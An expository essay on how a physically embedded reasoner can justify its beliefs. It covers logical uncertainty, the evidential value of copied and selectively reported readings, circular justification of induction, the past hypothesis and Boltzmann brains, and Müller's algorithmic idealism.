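In ordinary probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1. A Bayesian agent that knows its own code and its inputs should therefore know what it is about to do, even if working this out would take a million years. Researchers hope to replace this ideal with a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. For example, an agent that knows how to test whether a 400-digit number is prime might reasonably give it a 1% chance before running the test. It could treat its own future choices in a similar way, as facts that follow from its code but it hasn't yet worked out.

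Logical uncertainty also makes ordinary evidence harder to use. To update on a reading of the 90% gauge, a person needs to know that the gauge is nine times as likely to show heads if the coin is heads as if it is tails. But a theory of physics may imply a definite result for tomorrow's experiment that nobody has finished calculating. When the result arrives, nobody can say whether it supports the theory, because P(e | h) in Bayes' rule is unknown. Demski and Garrabrant compare probability to a set of scales and logic to a growing tree, and say that without knowing all the tree's branches, one can't tell where to put the weights.

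Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities to mathematical statements can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. This limits the obvious method of assigning probabilities to statements and updating them whenever a proof turns up. An agent that can calculate its probabilities must start with a prior that contains no correct hypothesis. According to Demski and Garrabrant, its beliefs may then swing back and forth forever as it learns more true mathematics, instead of settling on reasonable estimates.

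The usual test for good probabilities also fails. It requires that an agent never accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. An ideal Bayesian meets this requirement, but an agent with limited time cannot protect itself against everyone who might have calculated further than it has. For example, somebody who has already factored a large number can bet on its factors against an agent that hasn't and be certain to win.

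In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues weakened this test in *Logical Induction*, requiring only that an agent's probabilities resist betting strategies that are quick to compute. Demski and Garrabrant describe this work as an early attempt at a version of Solomonoff's theory of prediction that also covers mathematical uncertainty. The weaker test doesn't require an agent to know every consequence of its beliefs, which no embedded agent could do. But it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that is unsure about most of mathematics may still be able to work out which bill it will take.

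## Whether a physical reasoner can trust its own methods

A scientist who tests an instrument relies on other instruments, her memory and her own reasoning, all of which are physical processes inside the world she is studying. The example of the gauge that reports a coin correctly nine times in ten is enough to show which practices keep her beliefs correlated with the facts and which break the correlation. It is harder to say why she should trust that analysis, since she carries it out with the same brain that formed those beliefs.

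### Replication, copying and records

Suppose three gauges, each correct 90% of the time with independent errors, read the same fair coin and all show heads. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the coin is heads and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it is tails, so the odds of heads are 729 to 1. If three people instead write down the reading of a single gauge, all three will write heads with probability 0.9 if the coin is heads and 0.1 if it is tails, so the odds are only 9 to 1. Similarly, three newspapers that print the same witness's story provide no more evidence than one.

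Readers often don't know whether reports are independent, and even a slight suspicion of copying greatly weakens the evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the three reports are copies, they all say heads with probability 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.746 if the coin is heads, and 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.011 if it is tails. The odds drop from 729 to 1 to about 68 to 1.

Too much agreement can be a sign that gauges are copying one another. Three independent gauges all agree only 73% of the time, so they would agree on ten coins in a row only about 4% of the time. Copies always agree, so ten unanimous rounds favour copying over independence by about 23 to 1. For the same reason, a scientific result gains most from a second laboratory that uses its own samples, instruments and analysis. A laboratory that borrows the first one's faulty reagent may repeat its mistake.

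Copies are still useful for preserving a reading. If someone reads the gauge and later relies on a memory that is right about the reading nine times in ten, the memory matches the coin 82% of the time, which gives odds of about 4.6 to 1. A note made on the spot that records the reading correctly 99 times in 100 matches the coin 89.2% of the time, which gives odds of about 8.3 to 1. Neither can give better odds than the 9 to 1 from the gauge itself.

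Reasoning can't add to the information in the readings, but mistakes in reasoning can lose some of it. A colleague who checks the reasoning helps as a second gauge does, if the colleague doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the original reasoner.

### Conclusions chosen in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Bottom Line* describes a person who writes a conclusion at the bottom of a page and then fills in the arguments above it. If the person would have written "heads" however a coin landed, that conclusion is no better as evidence about the coin than a gauge stuck on one reading. The arguments may include real observations, but the person chose them to support the conclusion.

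Suppose a reporter who favours heads takes 30 readings and passes on three that show heads, if there are that many. A listener who thinks these were the only readings will calculate odds of 729 to 1 in favour of heads. But 30 readings will almost certainly include at least three heads if the coin is heads, and will do so about 59% of the time if it is tails, so the report's real likelihood ratio is about 1.7 to 1. With 100 readings to choose from, it is almost exactly 1 to 1. The omitted readings might have settled the question, since a full record of three heads and 27 tails would favour tails by 9²⁴ to 1, or about 8 × 10²² to 1.

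A listener who knows how the reporter selects readings can recover some of what is missing. If the reporter took exactly three readings and left out any tails, a report of two heads means the third reading was tails. The odds are then 9 to 1, not the 81 to 1 that two heads alone would give. Medical researchers register trials before starting them partly so that readers can tell if results are missing.

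Choosing when to stop does no such damage if the reporter reports every reading. Suppose the reporter keeps taking readings until heads lead by three. If the coin is heads, this will eventually happen. If it is tails, the probability that it ever happens is (1/9)³, or one in 729, even with unlimited readings. The full record therefore still favours heads by 729 to 1, whatever the reporter hoped to find.

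### Epistemology as a branch of science

These calculations assume that the gauge is accurate. Somebody had to learn that by testing the gauge with other instruments, which also needed testing. Some philosophers hoped to end this regress by building science up from immediate sensory experience, which seemed impossible to doubt. W. V. Quine argued in *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969) that the project had failed, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed.

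Quine proposed studying how people get from sensory stimulation to a theory of the world. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, would become part of psychology and so of natural science. It would use science to examine science, but Quine didn't consider this a vicious circle, because he had given up trying to support science with something more certain. Hemme attempts an account of this kind in *There and Back Again* (2022), starting from a physical description of the world and trying to arrive at agents who could have devised that description.

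In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988), Jaegwon Kim objected that Quine had changed the subject from which beliefs a person's evidence justifies, a question for epistemology, to which beliefs it causes, a question for psychology. If psychologists found that people give three copied reports as much weight as three independent ones, they could describe the habit and explain how it arose, but a description of how people reason doesn't by itself imply that they are reasoning badly. Kim also thought that a theory that leaves out justification must leave out knowledge, because knowledge requires justification.

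Kim also doubted that anyone could describe beliefs without using standards of good reasoning, because we work out what people believe partly by assuming they are mostly rational. The belief maps of Virgo and colleagues illustrate his point, since an observer may assign beliefs to a thermostat only if those beliefs change reasonably.

Quine later answered that rules of reasoning still have a place as a kind of engineering. An engineer can say how thick a beam ought to be if the bridge is to stay up. Similarly, anyone who wants accurate beliefs about the coin ought to count three copies as one reading, and the arithmetic shows why. This is a good answer to Kim for advice of this kind, but the advice depends on the gauge staying right nine times in ten, and the only evidence for that is its past performance.

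### Using induction to check induction

Yudkowsky discusses this problem in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). Someone who trusts induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past, may defend it by saying that it has always worked, but that argument is itself inductive. Yudkowsky thinks a person should use the argument anyway. People have to examine their minds with the minds they have, and he argues that they should do this as well as they can and treat every method as open to question, including the ones they are using.

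A reasoner who trusts anti-induction, and so expects the future to differ from the past, can argue in the same way. If asked why she still uses a method that has always failed, she can reply that its past failures mean it is bound to work next time.

In a simple model, an inductive forecaster and an anti-inductive one can be equally confident in their methods when each judges her method by its own standard. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard inductive rule, puts the chance of another success at (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). A forecaster with 90 correct predictions out of 100 therefore gives her next one a 91/102 chance of being correct, or about 89%. An anti-inductive forecaster uses failures in place of successes, so if she has been wrong 90 times out of 100, she also gives her next prediction a 91/102 chance of being correct.

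Yudkowsky's approach excludes some bad circular arguments. A book's claim to be true is no evidence that it is, because the claim would be there either way. An inductive check on induction is better because it can fail. If the first forecaster had been right only ten times, her rule would have given her next prediction a probability of 11%, giving her a reason to change her method.

But the anti-inductive check can fail too. If the second forecaster had been right 90 times, she would have expected to be wrong next time. Her confidence responds to her record. An observer who trusts induction would say that it responds in the wrong direction, but that judgment relies on induction. Requiring that a method be able to fail its own test therefore excludes the book but not anti-induction.

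Yudkowsky accepts that no argument would persuade every possible mind, and he cares more about being right than being consistent. His advice to use one's current methods to examine those same methods works for a reasoner whose methods are already fairly good. For example, people used memory and arithmetic to discover that memory is unreliable, and started writing things down. The advice fails if the starting methods are bad enough. Inheriting a habit of reasoning doesn't show that it is reliable either, since natural selection has tested it only on the past.

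Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, prove how little a circle can establish. Suppose that a makes b nearly certain and b makes a nearly certain. By Bayes' rule,

P(a) / P(b) = P(a | b) / P(b | a) ≈ 1

so a and b are about equally probable. They may both have a probability of 95% or both have a probability of one in a million, and nothing in the circle favours either. A circle ties its claims together, but the probability has to come from somewhere else.

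### Records and the low-entropy past

Memory is the hardest case, because people need it to learn how well their methods have worked. In *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, Wolpert and Kipper (2024) define a memory system as a physical system whose present state can provide information about the outside world at some other time. Some of these systems work equally well for the past and the future. For example, an astronomer who knows where the planets are now can calculate where they were last year or will be next year.

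Other memory systems provide information only about the past, and Wolpert and Kipper find that all known examples depend on the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy rises with time. A line of footprints on a beach is evidence that someone walked there only if we assume that the sand was smooth beforehand, which is an orderly, low-entropy state. Otherwise, the marks might have been there all along. Inferring meteor impacts from craters on the Moon relies on the same kind of assumption. Wolpert and colleagues think that human memory must also work this way, although nobody knows the details.

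Rovelli's *Memory and Entropy* explains in physical terms why the world contains so many traces of the past. It proves that separate systems will produce these traces if they differ in temperature and that difference takes a long time to disappear. The temperature difference is a form of low entropy left over from the past.

The laws of motion that physicists use to explain the second law work equally well backwards in time. An ice cube in warm water will probably be smaller in ten minutes, because far more arrangements of the molecules lead to a smaller cube than to a larger one. If we know only the present state of the glass, the same count implies that the cube was probably smaller ten minutes ago too, and that it formed by chance. People reject this conclusion because they remember ice cubes coming from freezers.

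Assuming that the glass started with a large ice cube only moves the problem to an earlier time. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that the count then implies that the large cube formed by chance out of something more disordered. The same happens with any starting time except the beginning of the universe, which has nothing before it. Many physicists and philosophers therefore accept the past hypothesis, which *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) defines as the claim that the universe began in a low-entropy state. The philosopher David Albert coined the term in 2000.

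The case for trusting records is circular. Records are reliable only if entropy was lower in the past, and the evidence for this consists of telescope data, notebooks and memories, all of which are records.

### The Boltzmann brain argument

*Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) states that, without the past hypothesis, the present state of the world, including everyone's memories, is statistically much more likely to be a random fluctuation than the product of the past those memories describe.

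A Boltzmann brain is the smallest random fluctuation that could think, something like a single brain with false memories, surrounded by disorder. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) traces the idea to Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that the universe might be infinitely old and mostly at maximum entropy. The orderly region around us would then be a rare fluctuation. Arthur Eddington objected in 1931 that larger drops in entropy are exponentially rarer than smaller ones, so an observer in such a universe should expect only as much order as an observer needs. Richard Feynman argued that if our order were a fluctuation, we should find disorder whenever we looked somewhere new, and we don't.

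Carroll estimates that the chance of a Boltzmann brain, a brain that appears by random fluctuation, is about e^(−10^66), so the expected number in a universe that lasts only as long as ours has so far is effectively zero. The number of ordinary observers, even on a very generous estimate, is at most 10^124. But if a universe of the same size lasted about e^(10^122) seconds, it would produce around e^(10^122) Boltzmann brains, and ordinary observers would be a negligible minority. The leading model of cosmology arguably predicts a universe that lasts long enough, although Carroll doubts that it would produce such fluctuations.

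Feynman's test can't settle the matter for someone who already takes seriously the possibility that the order around them is a random fluctuation. A universe that produces such fluctuations also contains larger ones, with observers who find order wherever they look. The memory of having looked somewhere new and found order is also a present record, so it too could have arisen by fluctuation.

Carroll objects that a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains is "cognitively unstable". A person who believed it would have to conclude that the experiments supporting it probably never happened. The theory could still be true, but nobody could have good reasons for believing it.

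Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, make a similar case. The argument for Boltzmann brains starts from the laws of physics and present data. But laws relate one time to another, so physicists can't infer them from present data alone. They also need data about the past, which they get from records. If the records are reliable, entropy was lower in the past and we aren't Boltzmann brains. If they aren't, we have no reason to believe the laws, and the argument loses a premise.

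They compare the mistake in the argument for Boltzmann brains to convicting a man called Bob on the basis of one security video. The video shows Bob in the house at the time of the murder. He was angry with the victim, and his fingerprints are on the gun. A second video shows a robber taking Bob's gun and firing it. Someone who hides the second video can make a false conclusion look very probable. Likewise, the argument relies on laws that people learned from records but discards the records.

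Rovelli and Wolpert answer the objection that the laws hold whether or not anyone has evidence for them. They say that a probability depends on what someone knows, and that we consider the laws reliable only because we consider our records reliable. They admit that it is circular to trust records because of the second law and the second law because of records, but they think the circle is harmless as long as the resulting picture is coherent, useful and predictive. This is close to Yudkowsky's defence of induction and has the same weakness, because the evidence that the picture has been predictive also consists of records.

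### Which moments to take as given

A year later, Rovelli and Wolpert, now with Jordan Scharnhorst, drew a more cautious conclusion. They treat the entropy of the universe as a random process that works the same way in both directions of time. To calculate what such a process probably did, one has to say at which moments its entropy is already known, and the physics of the process doesn't specify those moments.

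The choice of what to take as given makes a large difference in the example of a box of 100 molecules that move at random between the left and right halves. After half an hour, each molecule has a 75% chance of being on the side where it started, and after an hour, a 62.5% chance. Entropy is highest when the molecules are evenly divided, so once more than half are on the left, a larger number there means lower entropy. The table gives the expected number on the left given that all 100 were there an hour ago, that 90 are there now, or both.

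| Taken as given | An hour ago | Half an hour ago | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start only | 100 | 75 | 62.5 |
| The present only | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Both | 100 | 86 | 90 |

The first row resembles the past hypothesis, with entropy rising steadily from an orderly start. The second resembles the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, with entropy falling from a higher past value to its present one. All three rows use the same laws.

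Wolpert and colleagues argue that good Bayesian reasoning requires taking everything one knows as given. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis leaves out the evidence about the early universe, while the past hypothesis leaves out the present entropy. They think leaving out the present entropy is arguably worse, because we know it at least as well as the entropy of the Big Bang, which cosmologists infer through a long chain of reasoning.

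Using both moments rules out the standard Boltzmann brain hypothesis, but it can imply, oddly, that entropy has recently fallen. In the last row of the table, entropy was higher half an hour ago than it is now, so the second law holds over the whole hour but not over the last half hour. *Closed Quantum Boltzmann Bridges* (2026) also finds, in a model where all the particles start in one chamber, that taking both ends as given can produce a very different curve from taking only the start. Entropy falls in this way only if the present is more orderly than one would expect from the past. If 62 or 63 molecules were on the left now, the expected number half an hour ago would be about 75, as in the first row.

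The charge of self-undermining can refute one argument that we are Boltzmann brains, but it can't show that we aren't. Let a be the claim that our records are reliable and b the claim that we are Boltzmann brains. The charge is that a makes b very likely, while b makes a very unlikely. By Bayes' rule, a is then much less probable than b, which is impossible if a is nearly certain. So either a isn't nearly certain or at least one of the two conditional claims is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

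A variant of the hypothesis avoids the contradiction. Suppose the universe fluctuated into a low-entropy state in the year 1000 and entropy has been rising ever since. Every experiment in modern physics then happened as recorded, so we have good evidence for the laws of physics. But the Roman Empire never existed, and its ruins appeared by chance. The usual Boltzmann brain hypothesis puts the fluctuation in the present, and a version of the past hypothesis puts it at the Big Bang.

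Wolpert and colleagues conclude that cosmological observations are the only reason to prefer the past hypothesis to the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, and that using those observations requires first assuming they are reliable. They don't favor either hypothesis, since any choice depends on a prior that physics doesn't supply.

A prior that favours short descriptions would assign more probability to the past hypothesis than to the variant that starts in the year 1000. The world of that year contained ruins, fossils and old trees with rings, and a hypothesis that makes them all accidents has to specify them one by one, while one that starts with a smooth early universe does not. This seems the best reason to believe that the Romans existed, but it relies on a preference for simplicity, and using that preference's past successes to support it requires trusting the records of those successes.

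### Starting from the next experience

*Algorithmic Idealism* (Müller, 2026) makes such a preference the foundation of its theory. Müller starts with what an agent should expect to experience next and tries to derive the world from that, whereas most accounts of embedded agents start with a physical world and ask how an agent inside it could know anything.

Müller introduces the question with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate it after his death. The patient asks his doctor, a former physicist, whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a computer running a program later, and that there is nothing more to know. Müller finds this unsatisfactory, because the patient is about to have some experience or none. He sees the same gap in the Boltzmann brain problem. Cosmology may predict how many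 Boltzmann brains there are, but turning those numbers into expectations about one's own next experience requires an additional assumption.

Müller's theory has two postulates. The first is that an agent at any moment is a pattern of information, called a self state, and that nothing outside this pattern matters to what the agent is. The second is that the next self state is random, with probabilities given by a universal method of induction. Induction normally guides an agent's beliefs about a world that follows its own laws, but Müller treats it as the law that governs how one self state follows another.

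In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a string of zeros and ones that grows one bit at a time. The normalised form of Solomonoff's universal prior gives the chance of each next bit. For example, after a long run of n ones, the chance of a zero is usually of the order of 1/n, so regular patterns tend to continue. Because the prior depends on the choice of programming language, Müller counts only results that hold for every choice as predictions.

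The external world then appears as an approximation. Müller proves that for any computable random process μ, the agent's probabilities converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. This lower bound is higher for simpler processes. Once the probabilities have converged, the agent can treat its world as a larger computation that contains it, started in a simple state and follows simple laws. Individual events may still be complicated, just as a fair coin follows a simple law but produces irregular sequences.

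A further problem is that an agent's world might contain a friend whose behaviour didn't correspond to anybody's experience. Müller argues that if the friend's brain holds enough data, the probabilities that govern the friend's experience will approximately match those that govern the friend's behaviour in the agent's world. So if you can expect to see your friend watching the sunrise tomorrow, your friend can expect to see the sunrise too. In unusual cases, the two sets of probabilities might not match.

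On this theory, an agent should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. Ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains with the same pattern are all copies of one self state, and Müller denies that the agent is really one copy and not another. The agent's next state depends only on the pattern. If the pattern contains memories of an orderly life on a planet, induction makes it likely that this life will continue.

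This removes the need to assume a low-entropy past, but only by assuming that induction works. An anti-inductive reasoner could write a second postulate with the opposite rule. Müller can reply that his version reproduces ordinary physics, which is an achievement for such a sparse theory. But that reply relies on records of what ordinary physics has predicted.

The bit model also assumes perfect memory. Bits are only ever added, so each self state contains all the earlier ones, and an agent's record of its past can't be false. Müller calls this unrealistic and is trying to construct a version in which agents can forget. For now, his theorems about the external world apply only to agents whose memories are reliable by definition.
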